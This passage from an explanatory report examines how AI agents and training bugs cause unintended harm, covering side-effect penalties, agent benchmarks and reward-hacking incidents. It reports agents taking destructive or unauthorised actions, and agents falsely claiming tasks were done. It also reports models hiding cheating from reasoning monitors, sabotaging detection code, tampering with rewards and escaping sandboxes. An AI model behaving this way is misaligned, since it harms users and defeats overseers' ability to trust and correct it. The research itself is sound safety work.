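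Dulac and colleagues observe, however, that people build tightly coupled systems, which have little slack, because these often do more and work more efficiently. A limit of ten servers an hour would have protected the maintenance company's customers, but those customers were paying for an agent that could handle 200 a minute.

### Errors among AI agents

Mistakes are more likely to spread among AI agents when the agents don't check what they receive. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* warns that a seemingly competent agent can unexpectedly fail at an easy task, and that the next agent typically builds on the bad result, whereas a human colleague might have questioned it.

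Hammond and colleagues tested something similar in February 2025. They had GPT-3.5, already an old model then, repeatedly rewrite 100 BuzzFeed news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone. After each rewrite, they asked it ten factual questions about the original article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, equivalent to losing about 6% of the remaining correct answers each time. Some of that loss must be omission, since a humorous version of a news story leaves things out, so the experiment measures the loss of information more than the multiplication of errors.

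Newer experiments have found milder effects. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 short chains in which GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B answered in turn, each reading the original question and the earlier answers, and scored every answer from 0 to 1 for false or unsupported claims. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, so by this measure the later agents filtered errors out. But factual accuracy slipped from 0.789 to 0.769, so by that measure they added a few. A language model did part of the scoring, and it may have the same blind spots as the models it scored.

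Yu and colleagues found a small loss when only one agent received the false statement, which suggests the same conclusion. Neither study counted affected systems, so neither gives a reproduction number, but isolated mistakes tended to fade in both. The gloomy view seems too strong as a general rule, though it fits better when the agents all start from the same wrong information.

Something can spread among agents much faster when it is designed to. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Gu and colleagues in which one crafted image subverted networks of up to a million agents. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. This was an attack, not an accident, but it shows that agents are not always varied or sensible enough to stop something from spreading through a whole network.

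All of these experiments concern text, where a later agent may correct an earlier one's wrong answer. When an agent deletes a file from a server, later agents can't read it. Their results may therefore overstate how well agents that act on servers can fix each other's mistakes.

### When connection limits the damage

Network connections also help people find and repair faults. When one customer reports a fault, a company that runs its agent centrally can stop or correct every copy at once. Without a network, a technician would have to visit each machine. A company that releases a model for download gives up most of this advantage, since it can't recall copies that run on other people's computers.

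Records of what passed between systems can also help find the source of a fault. Yu and colleagues switched off one agent's function in a team and used their model of how errors travel to look for the source. They found it 77% of the time, but only 43% of the time when they just compared each agent's behaviour before and after the fault. In a related test that allowed one repair per team, repairing the agent their method selected raised the team's accuracy from about 17% to about 31%, close to the 32% of a healthy team. These were small teams with complete records, which owners of separate systems on the internet rarely have.

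A repair helps only if people install it. Microsoft released a patch for the SQL Server flaw months before Slammer exploited it, but at least 75,000 machines were still vulnerable. Automatic updates would reach such machines, but they can spread a new fault within minutes, just as they can a repair, as CrowdStrike's faulty security update did in 2024.

Diversity and barriers limit the spread of a fault without anyone having to react. If a fault has a reproduction number of 1.2 and a fifth of the systems it contacts are immune, the number falls to 0.96 and the spread dies out. Any immune share above one-sixth would be enough. Diversity also limits common-mode failures. A company that divides its customers evenly among five unrelated models can lose only a fifth of them to a fault in one model. However, it has five models' worth of faults to find, so it may well have more accidents, though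 smaller ones. This trade-off suits someone who worries more about catastrophe than about everyday losses.

Slammer also showed that software diversity gives limited protection. Most computers on the internet did not run SQL Server and were immune, but many lost their connections anyway because they shared links with infected machines. Moore and colleagues wrote that running rare software offers less protection against a fast worm than people had assumed. They estimated that a worm like Slammer could infect a population of just 20,000 machines in under an hour.

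Whether connection does more harm than good depends mostly on timing. When one agent acts on many systems, the benefit of early detection outweighs the harm if people can stop the agent while it has reached only a small part of the systems it can reach. When a fault spreads, people or automatic controls must stop each affected system before it affects, on average, one more. When a shared fault strikes every copy at the same moment, nobody has time to react, and the only protection comes from differences or barriers already in place.

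How soon people respond to a fault depends on whether anyone notices it. People noticed the Slammer worm because it flooded their networks. Moore and colleagues warned that if it had spread for ten minutes and then gone quiet, identifying it would probably have taken hours or days, and many infected machines might never have been found. A faulty agent that deletes rarely used files would be similarly hard to notice.

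The people responding also need a way to stop the fault without stopping everything else. Operators could easily block the Slammer worm because it used a network port (a numbered channel for one kind of traffic) that little else needed. If it had used the port for ordinary web pages, blocking that port might have done more harm than the worm. Most AI agents reach other computers through ordinary web traffic, so an operator who wants to cut off a faulty agent has to pick out its traffic from everyone else's. Stopping the agent prevents further damage, but neither that nor correcting the code restores the hundred servers that had no backups.

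## Side effects in theory and in controlled tests

Engineers can stop a bug from doing further harm by correcting the code, but a side effect may leave them with no error to correct, because the program is doing exactly what they wrote.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates side effects with a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in its path, and the robot will probably knock it over. Suppose the robot earns 50 points for delivering the box and loses one point per step. If the straight route takes six steps and the detour takes eight, smashing the vase scores 44 and sparing it scores 42. A better planner would find the shorter route more reliably. The reward doesn't include the vase, and even a tiny gain in something an objective counts outweighs any damage to things it omits.

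The designers could subtract points for a broken vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every possible side effect. Amodei and colleagues expected the unlisted changes to be bad on average, because the existing state of a room tends to reflect what people want. They also noticed that side effects vary less than tasks do. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so one general remedy might work for both.

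A programmer who checked the maintenance agent's code against its specification would find the mistake about slow servers, but not the slowdown of the directory service, which the specification doesn't mention. Even if the program were mathematically proven to meet its specification, it could still cause other businesses to lose the service.

### Charging the agent for what it changes

The general remedy is to subtract a penalty from the task reward:

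total reward = r − λ · d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world, s′ is a *baseline* state to compare it with, d measures how far apart they are, and λ sets the size of the penalty for a deviation. The penalty has to deter damage that the task doesn't require while still allowing damage that it does. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares a robot that could walk around a vase with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. If each breakage counts as a deviation of 1, smashing the vase gains 2 points and the omelette earns 50, then any λ between 2 and 50 protects the vase but still lets the robot break an egg.

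A simple d would count everything that differs between the two states. Krakovna and colleagues proposed counting lost options instead, with a measure called *relative reachability*:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states x. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In a world without chance, it equals γⁿ if the fastest route takes n steps, where γ is slightly below 1, and it equals 0 if there is no route. The penalty for moving a chair is very small because the agent can move it back. The penalty for smashing a vase is much larger because the agent can no longer reach any state with that vase intact. A cruder measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. It gives the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred, so an agent that has broken one has no reason to avoid breaking the others.

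Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised the idea from reaching states to achieving goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, replaces the task reward R for taking action a in state s with

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Each Qᵢ is the most that the agent could still earn towards auxiliary goal i, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and smashing the vase makes the first impossible but leaves the second unaffected. The penalty is then 10/20, or 0.5. At the λ of 0.67 that Turner and colleagues normally used, this subtracts about a third of the one point the agent earns for finishing its task.

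The auxiliary goals need not be related to the task. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in one of their small test worlds five were enough. They reasoned that serious damage interferes with so many goals that it probably also interferes with the one the designers failed to specify.

Their formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its own off switch can achieve more afterwards, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In their tests, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents with the full method did not.

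Penalties of this kind could also limit the damage from some bugs. Under relative reachability, an agent receives a small penalty for deleting a file if it has copied the file first, and a large one otherwise. The maintenance agent would therefore have had a reason to make backups.

### How a baseline can backfire

A bad choice of s′ can make an agent behave worse than it would with no penalty. Two of the small grid-worlds that Krakovna and colleagues built show how, and a simplified version is easy to work through by hand.

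A conveyor belt carries a vase towards a drop, where it will break at step 4 of a 20-step episode. The agent gets 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. If we ignore the agent's own position, there are three possible states: the vase is on the belt, safely off it, or broken. The agent can reach all three from either intact state, but a broken vase stays broken, so breaking the vase makes two of the three states unreachable. If gains and losses of reachability both count and delays don't, d is 2/3. With λ = 3, the agent then loses 2 points for every step on which its vase is intact and the baseline vase is broken, or the reverse.

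Suppose the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, where the vase is broken from step 4 onwards. If the agent rescues the vase and leaves it alone, it collects 50 points, loses 2 on each of the remaining 17 steps and finishes with 16. If it puts the vase back after collecting the 50 points, the vase breaks at step 6, so the agent loses points on only two steps and finishes with 46. The agent therefore scores higher by saving the vase and then destroying it, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*.

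Using the starting state as the baseline solves that problem, because the vase was intact at the start. But it creates another when the belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry customer, who will eat it at step 4, and the agent earns 50 points for an unrelated errand. Eating the sushi is as irreversible as breaking the vase, so an agent that leaves the plate alone loses 34 points when the customer eats, while an agent that takes the plate off the belt loses none. Stopping the meal to avoid the penalty is called *interference*, and Amodei and colleagues had predicted it for any agent penalized for differences from the starting state.

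A third baseline, *stepwise inaction*, compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. To catch delayed effects, the agent works out what would happen if it stood still afterwards in both cases. Rescuing the vase then costs 2 points once, and putting it back costs another 2. The agent's final scores are:

| Baseline | Rescue the vase and keep it safe | Rescue it and put it back | Leave the sushi | Take the sushi |
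| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | 50 | 20 | 16 | 50 |
| Agent never acted | 16 | 46 | 50 | 16 |
| Stepwise inaction | 48 | 46 | 50 | 48 |

Only stepwise inaction favours the right choice in both cases. Krakovna and colleagues found similar results when they trained agents in the full versions and scored them from 0 for the bad behaviour to 1 for the best. Agents with relative reachability and the starting-state baseline scored 0 on the sushi task, and most versions of the "never acted" baseline scored 0 on the vase task. Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 and 0.98 respectively, so the penalties had created both problems.

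The penalties did help in a third world, from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments. The shortest path in that world pushes a box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. An agent without a penalty scored 0, and agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored close to 1.

Stepwise inaction has a weakness too, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so an agent that compares its actions with doing nothing receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. An agent halfway through moving a customer's database would face a similar problem, because stopping there might be its most destructive option.

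### From SafeLife to language models

These grid-worlds had dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for building some patterns or removing others. Green patterns, which do not affect the reward, correspond to the vase. The first agents trained on this test did their tasks well but tended to cause large side effects.

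In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. Their agent first wandered at random while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number large. This arbitrary goal worked surprisingly well. On the easiest building task, the agent caused 27.8% as many side effects as an agent with no penalty. On a task where new cells kept appearing at random, it caused 39% as many and earned 11% more reward. It did less well on a more crowded building task, where it caused 63% as many and earned less reward, and on a task of removing cells, where it caused three quarters as many.

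The penalty's weight, λ, was also hard to set. At five times the usual value the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Turner and colleagues added that the penalty shapes what an agent has learned by the end of training, but the agent can still make serious mistakes during training. This limitation matters for early versions of AI systems because some of them are training checkpoints with network access.

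Developers of language-model agents have not adopted these penalties as a standard method. One obstacle is computation, because exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is not feasible beyond grid-worlds. A machine with only forty on-off settings has about 10²⁴ pairs. The agent also needs a simulation of what would have happened without it, and nobody has such a simulation for other people's servers. Attainable utility preservation does not compare pairs of states, but it requires a good estimate of what the agent could achieve towards each auxiliary goal, and it provides no principled way to choose λ. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted this method to language models by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from other overseers and adjusting λ after each outcome.

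Even with a faster computer, the penalty would still measure how much changes, not whether anyone minds. Suppose a server holds many files, none of which the agent can recreate. Deleting any one of them makes every state in which that file exists unreachable, which is half of all states. If all states are weighted equally, deleting a company's accounts incurs the same penalty as deleting an old log. Krakovna and colleagues suggested learning weights from human feedback, but a language model has already learned a great deal about which files people care about. It often lacks information about what its particular user would allow.

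Research on these agents has been more practical. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied the agents' side effects in evaluations, while others have built guards outside the model that limit its permissions or block actions that are hard to reverse. *Revisable by Design* (2026) keeps the central idea of reachability without the calculation. It sorts actions into classes by whether anyone can undo them, with settled payments and the deletion of unique data in the worst class.

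### Tests of computer-using agents

In most of the recent tests, an agent receives an ordinary request on a disposable computer, and a program or another model then checks what else the agent did. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, wrote 90 tasks for agents that operate a whole desktop. In one, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder. The folder contains two scripts, and agents often chose one by its name and ran it without reading it, which deleted all the files. In another, the user asks for a 20,000-gigabyte disk partition, which is impossible. Some agents kept trying with more powerful commands until the machine could no longer start.

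Shayegani and colleagues tested AI agents for what they call *blind goal-directedness*, a tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether it is safe, feasible or sensible. Across nine models, agents showed this tendency in 80.8% of tasks and fully carried out the undesired action in 41.3%. The two smallest models carried it out in only about a fifth of tasks, but they showed the intention as often as most of the others and were less able to act on it. Another language model judged the runs, and it agreed with people on about 94% of labels in a sample of 48 runs, all from one model. OS-Harm, an earlier benchmark, had also used a language model as judge, reporting that fixed rules were too narrow for the variety of things an agent can do.

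Some of these tasks do not involve side effects in the strict sense, because the request itself was the problem. One example is a request to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarm-Bench*, isolated the side effect more cleanly. In one of their 150 tasks, a user wants a script that appends one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. An agent met the requirement by emptying the source file after copying it. The merged file was correct, but the user lost the contents of the source file, which nobody had asked the agent to change. Four agents completed 95.1% of the tasks on average, but in 58.2% of all runs they completed the task and also caused the harm that the testers were looking for, so a company that checked only for correct results would have counted those runs as successes.

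Office work produced lower rates. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised action, such as contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and averaged 8.4% otherwise. It was about twice as high when the task involved several tools or interdependent items as when the items were independent.

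#### The software around the model

The largest of these tests found that the rate of out-of-scope actions can depend more on the product a model runs in than on the model itself. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 7,500 trials on 500 harmless requests, using six models in four coding products. A typical request was to clean up a folder that contained some rubbish and the only copy of a set of passwords. The share of trials with an out-of-scope action ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 27.7% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, a product that asks before continuing. This caution didn't seem to stop agents from finishing their work, since those in OpenHands completed slightly more of their tasks, although the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out.

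These rates are probably somewhat too high. A person rechecked 50 trials and found that about a quarter of those the automatic rules had flagged were acceptable. All of these wrongly flagged trials came from one type of scenario.

Qu and colleagues also tested whether stating the limits helps. They used 76 pairs of requests, identical except that one version spelled out what the agent was allowed to do. Removing that text raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and from zero to 17.1% for another model, GLM-4.6. The effect on GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points in the larger set, where many other features of the request also varied. Explicit limits help, but users can only state the ones they think of, which is the same problem as with listing vases.

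#### Reading the rates

Both teams selected tasks that produced the behaviour they were studying, so these figures don't show that agents damage something in half of everyday jobs. Shayegani and colleagues refined their tasks in trial runs until the tasks reliably produced the behaviour. Chen and colleagues had one model reword ordinary tasks, up to five times each, until a weaker agent both did the job and caused harm. The first rewording worked in 16% to 21% of cases. They then kept the best 150 of the 1,046 tasks they had found. People who checked 25 of those judged four to be unfair tests. The 58.2% therefore shows that tasks found to cause harm with weaker models can also do so with stronger ones, but it gives little indication of how often users write such tasks by accident.

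Rates from different tests are not comparable either, as *SEAM* (2026) points out, because each test counts different harms. *SEAM*'s tasks contain everyday hazards, such as an allergy, that an agent can recognise only by combining two harmless-looking facts. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) counts only goal-directed actions and excludes failures of capability, so it might not count the maintenance agent's deletions, which came from false information.

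### Whether newer models do better

Comparisons within one test are more informative, and newer models do better in most of them. Anthropic tests whether models take destructive actions in a production setting, meaning a system that a business relies on. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also restarted earlier coding sessions just before a destructive step. *Claude Code*, from the same set of summaries, reports that Mythos Preview took such steps less often than Opus 4.6.

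In *ScopeBench* (2026), greater ability did not make agents less careful. Caldwell and Harley wrote 30 security-testing tasks that an agent could finish only by exceeding its given limits, so the correct response was to give up. Opus 4.8 scored 10 percentage points higher than Sonnet 4.6 on ability and 35.6 points higher on respecting the limits.

The progress is uneven, however. On the tasks from Chen and colleagues, the rate of harmful completion was 72.0% for Opus 4.8 and 56.2% for Opus 5, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. For OpenAI's models, the rates were 53.7% for GPT-5.5-Pro and 50.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. Yet *claude fable 5*, a copy of a later Anthropic report, places Mythos 5 slightly behind the older Mythos Preview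 in behavioural tests.

According to that report, Mythos 5 also sometimes acts destructively in pursuit of a user's goal, and its internal activity indicates that it is aware the action is transgressive. Such an agent is not much like the robot whose objective omitted the vase, because it has the relevant information and goes ahead anyway. This kind of side effect is therefore close to misalignment.

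Expected harm also depends on how severe each accident is. *Section 4a*, another of the outside summaries, describes Mythos Preview's destructive actions as unusually rare but more dramatic when they occur. The fall from 8.2% to 0.8% is about tenfold. If each remaining accident did ten times as much damage, the expected harm would be the same but concentrated in fewer, larger accidents, which would be worse for someone worried about catastrophe.

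### What a simulated computer leaves out

Even inside the test machine, the scoring misses some harms. Chen and colleagues check for one particular harm per task and look only at the final state, so they miss any other damage and any temporary change, such as a security setting that the agent loosened and later restored. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) observes that nobody can list every possible side effect in advance, and recommends a separate search through the record of the agent's actions. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 recognised tests at significant rates, which weakens the evidence from their clean runs.

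*Agents of Chaos* (2026) came closer to real conditions. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with agents that had email, a chat service, file storage and lasting memory in a live laboratory. The eleven cases it describes include destructive commands, runaway use of computing resources, and unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. Such a report would delay people in noticing a fault. But some of the researchers were deliberately trying to cause trouble, and the study describes selected cases without measuring how often they happen.

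The other tests mostly confine one agent to one small environment, where the worst outcome is a ruined virtual machine or some lost fictional records. They are good evidence that capable agents cause harm nobody asked for, even when the user has no malicious intent, but they provide almost no evidence of how far such harm would spread.

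## Bugs in training and what they do to a model

A bug in training code can keep doing harm after developers fix it, because the model has already learned from it.

### From a faulty score to a habit

In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers after each round of scored attempts to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The process does not separately check whether those attempts did what the developers wanted. Developers use the word *environment* for the task, the simulated computer the model works on, and the scoring program together.

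Suppose a model is being trained to repair a broken program. The scorer runs checks on the repaired program and awards one point if it counts no failures. Because of a bug, it also counts no failures when the program is too damaged for the checks to run. An honest attempt at repair earns the point 40% of the time, while wrecking the program earns it every time. At first, the model wrecks the program by accident in one attempt in a thousand.

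In a simple mathematical model of training, each round multiplies the odds of wrecking a program, relative to repairing it honestly, by e^(ηΔ). Wrecking scores higher than honest repair by an average of Δ, which is 0.6, and η sets the size of each adjustment. If η is 0.1, the AI wrecks 2% of the programs after 50 rounds, half after 115 and 99.9% after 230.

An engineer then corrects the scorer. Wrecking a program now earns nothing and an honest repair still earns 0.4 on average, so the odds move back toward repair, though more slowly because the difference in reward is smaller. The model needs another 172 rounds before it repairs as many programs as it wrecks, and 345 before wrecking is as rare as at the start. If training ends on the day of the correction, the model keeps the habit. The engineer would do better to restore a copy saved before the habit formed.

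A scoring fault that no attempt triggers has no effect on what the model learns, so some faults stay harmless until a more capable model happens to trigger them. The same internal numbers produce the model's behaviour on every task, so a habit learned in one environment can turn up in others.

### A reversed sign at OpenAI

The sign error at OpenAI is an early example, and the formula shows why it turned out so badly. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone. People picked the best of four continuations, 5,000 times in all, and a second model, the *reward model*, learned to predict their choices. Training then maximised this score:

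R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here x is the opening passage, y is the continuation, and r is the reward model's prediction of how much people would like y. The second term, the KL penalty, compares the probability of y under the model in training, π, with its probability under the original model, ρ. It stops the model from drifting from ordinary English as training raises r, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

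OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a bug, accidentally introduced while reorganising code, that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole reward formula would usually produce gibberish, because it turns the penalty for abandoning normal English into a bonus. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty itself, and the two reversals evidently cancelled out for that term. The model was therefore trained to write fluent English that people would rate poorly. The raters had instructions to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else.

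Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. If training under the formula runs to its optimum, each text ends up with a probability proportional to ρ · e^(r/β). Suppose one in a thousand of the original model's continuations is explicit, with an r of −3, while everything else scores 0 and β is 0.25. With the correct sign, explicit text falls to about six continuations in a billion. With the sign reversed, it rises to over 99%. If raters dislike gibberish just as much, but the original model produced it in only one continuation in a trillion, the reversed score raises that to still only about one in a billion.

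The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished. OpenAI suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the assembly line, so that anyone rating the text could stop the training. The model could only write text, so the accident did little harm beyond wasting the run.

The score can also be wrong without any coding error. In the same project, OpenAI told raters of news summaries to penalise inaccuracy but said nothing about copying. The raters wanted to work fast, and a summary that copies the article is easy to approve. After training, only 2.5% of the sentences in the model's summaries were new, down from 91.7%. The copying also made the summaries more accurate. The researchers judged 29 of 30 accurate, up from six of 30.

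Reward models remain a weak point. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained a modern reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one subject area, and its preferences reversed in seven other areas as well. The reversal was more complete than when they trained the underlying language model on the same data. They chose the bad data deliberately, and accidental labelling mistakes would presumably be more scattered. Still, a small error in one part of the scoring data could disproportionately affect what a model learns.

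### Learning to cheat

Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model earns a high training or test score without accomplishing the intended task. Wrecking the program in the example above was reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is the most detailed account of how a company deals with the problem. Anthropic published it on 31 August, after some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computers.

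Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier Anthropic model, tended to reward hack, which the company noticed only late in training. Anthropic then built tools to detect such behaviour. In February 2026 it saw signs of reward hacking in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some environments mentioned a reviewer, but the model also wrote these notes on tasks that didn't. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a copy saved before the model had learned the behaviour.

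The episode follows the pattern of the invented example, including the spread from one kind of task to another. It also shows that a company can undo such a habit with little effort if it catches the problem early. But the notes were easy to notice, and a habit that left no trace in the model's comments would have been harder to detect.

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Staff had to review each environment that the automated tools flagged, and they could not remove or repair faults as fast as new ones appeared. In April, the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software around them. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after repair.

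That figure is good evidence that early versions contain undiscovered faults, because these environments were already in the production mix at a company that had been checking for reward hacking for more than a year. It doesn't measure how much bad behaviour the models learned, since a task that is merely broken may not teach any particular behaviour. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

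### Cheating without mentioning it

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. Developers read this reasoning, or have another model read it, to check for cheating. A bug in training can make this check unreliable.

Suppose the scorer in the repair example deducts half a point whenever the model's written reasoning mentions the trick. An honest repair scores 0.4 on average, while wrecking the program scores 0.5 if the reasoning mentions the trick and a full point if it doesn't. The developers wanted the model to stop cheating, but it scores highest by continuing to cheat and leaving the trick out of its reasoning.

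In October 2026, Google reported this effect in a training run that scored the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

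The 61% drop is in word counts, so it overstates how much open cheating declined. A developer who judged the model by those counts would have thought it was improving. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the suspicious features did, every 1,000 hacks at the start would have become 1,260 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from 112 to 459, about four times as many, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 888 to 801.

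This was a small run, and no production model came out of it. Google compared it with a similar run that left the reasoning out of the scoring, and in that run the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. Scoring the reasoning is therefore the likely cause, although two runs are limited evidence.

Anthropic tries hard to avoid training on a model's written reasoning, because doing so may teach the model to hide what it is really thinking. This can make the reasoning, one of the main tools for finding mistakes, less reliable. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic discovered that a fraction of its runs had trained on it by accident, and traced the problem to several misconfigurations in code that had become messy over time. It hasn't said how much this changed the models.

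### Bugs that stay hidden for weeks

Bugs are easier to look for when developers know how the model is supposed to behave and millions of people use it every day, but finding them can still take weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three bugs in the software that runs finished models for customers, none of which changed the models themselves.

The longest-lasting bug began on 5 August, when the system started sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system shared out work made the problem worse, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The company deployed a fix on 4 September, but some platforms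 got it later.

Another bug, which began on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. This one was easy to see, and engineers reversed the change that caused it after eight days.

The remaining bug had been hidden for much longer, about eight months. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and added a workaround. In August 2025, engineers thought they had fixed the underlying cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been masking a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable words, which sometimes gave completely wrong results. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on.

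Anthropic tests its software changes and releases them to small groups first. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests is almost certain to appear in a random sample of 1,000, but recognising it was harder. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so its test scores barely moved, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Users reported problems from early August, but their accounts were contradictory and looked like the usual complaints.

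In practical terms, these bugs were ordinary software faults, because correcting the code restored the models' behaviour. A disposition learned in training would probably take longer to notice. It might appear only on certain tasks, and users would have no earlier, unaffected version of the new model to compare it with.

### What cheating teaches

Several experiments indicate that when a model learns to cheat on flawed tasks, the habit spreads far beyond them. If it didn't, the damage would be limited to some bad code and perhaps some flattering reports about it.

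In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, researchers trained models on examples of low-stakes cheating, each confined to a single exchange. The models then cheated in longer tasks, such as a game of chess. Some also gave answers about subjugating humanity or tried to avoid deletion by secretly copying themselves.

Anthropic tried something closer to real training in a November 2025 paper, summarised in IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. Its researchers gave a model information about how to cheat, then trained it in real coding environments used in Claude's development. As soon as the model learned to reward hack, its results got worse on every misalignment test. In 12% of trials, it tried to sabotage code that would have helped researchers detect such behaviour. When asked simple questions about its goals, it disguised them half the time.

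Standard safety training with conversational prompts made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Tests run only in chat would have missed this. Another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, worked better. When the researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, the wider misbehaviour almost disappeared. One plausible explanation is that a model learns to break rules in general when it cheats against its instructions, but learns only the specific cheat when it has permission. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic already uses this method on Claude.

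#### The model trained on 80 flawed environments

In 2026 Anthropic deliberately trained a model of the Opus class, its line of large models, on 80 real environments it had discarded, to see what effect they would have. Each environment had a known weakness: either monitoring had caught a model exploiting it in at least one actual training run, or reviewers had found that a model could exploit it.

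The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores and willing to do potentially harmful things to get them. Anthropic then tested it in simulated scenarios, some of which borrowed elements from that summer's incidents at AI companies. Another language model generated the reply to every command, so nothing the tested model did could reach a real computer. The tested model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack the simulated systems of both the company and outsiders. It was also willing to tamper with the program that computed its reward, and to give advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. In one type of scenario, it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

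For comparison, Anthropic ran the cybersecurity scenarios on a copy of the model from before the extra training and on several of its public models. None of them misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison with the earlier copy is more informative because it shows that not every model of this size and ability would have acted the same way.

The experiment supports the claim that enough scoring faults can produce a model willing to take long series of harmful actions. It is unclear how many faults are enough. All 80 environments in the experiment were exploitable, while somewhat over 10% of the production mix was flagged, including tasks that were broken but not exploitable. A stricter test would train a second copy of the model for just as long on repaired versions of the same 80 environments, to separate the effect of the faults from the effect of more training. Anthropic's summary doesn't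 mention such a copy. It also gives no rates, so "not to the same degree" could mean anything from almost never to fairly often.

The simulation is another weakness. A model may guess that the computers it is attacking aren't real and behave worse than it otherwise would, or it might behave better because it suspects a test. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* raises a broader difficulty with deliberately misaligned models. Researchers can't check how closely these models resemble a dangerous future model because nobody knows yet what one will look like, whereas biologists can compare a laboratory mouse with the animal they want to understand.

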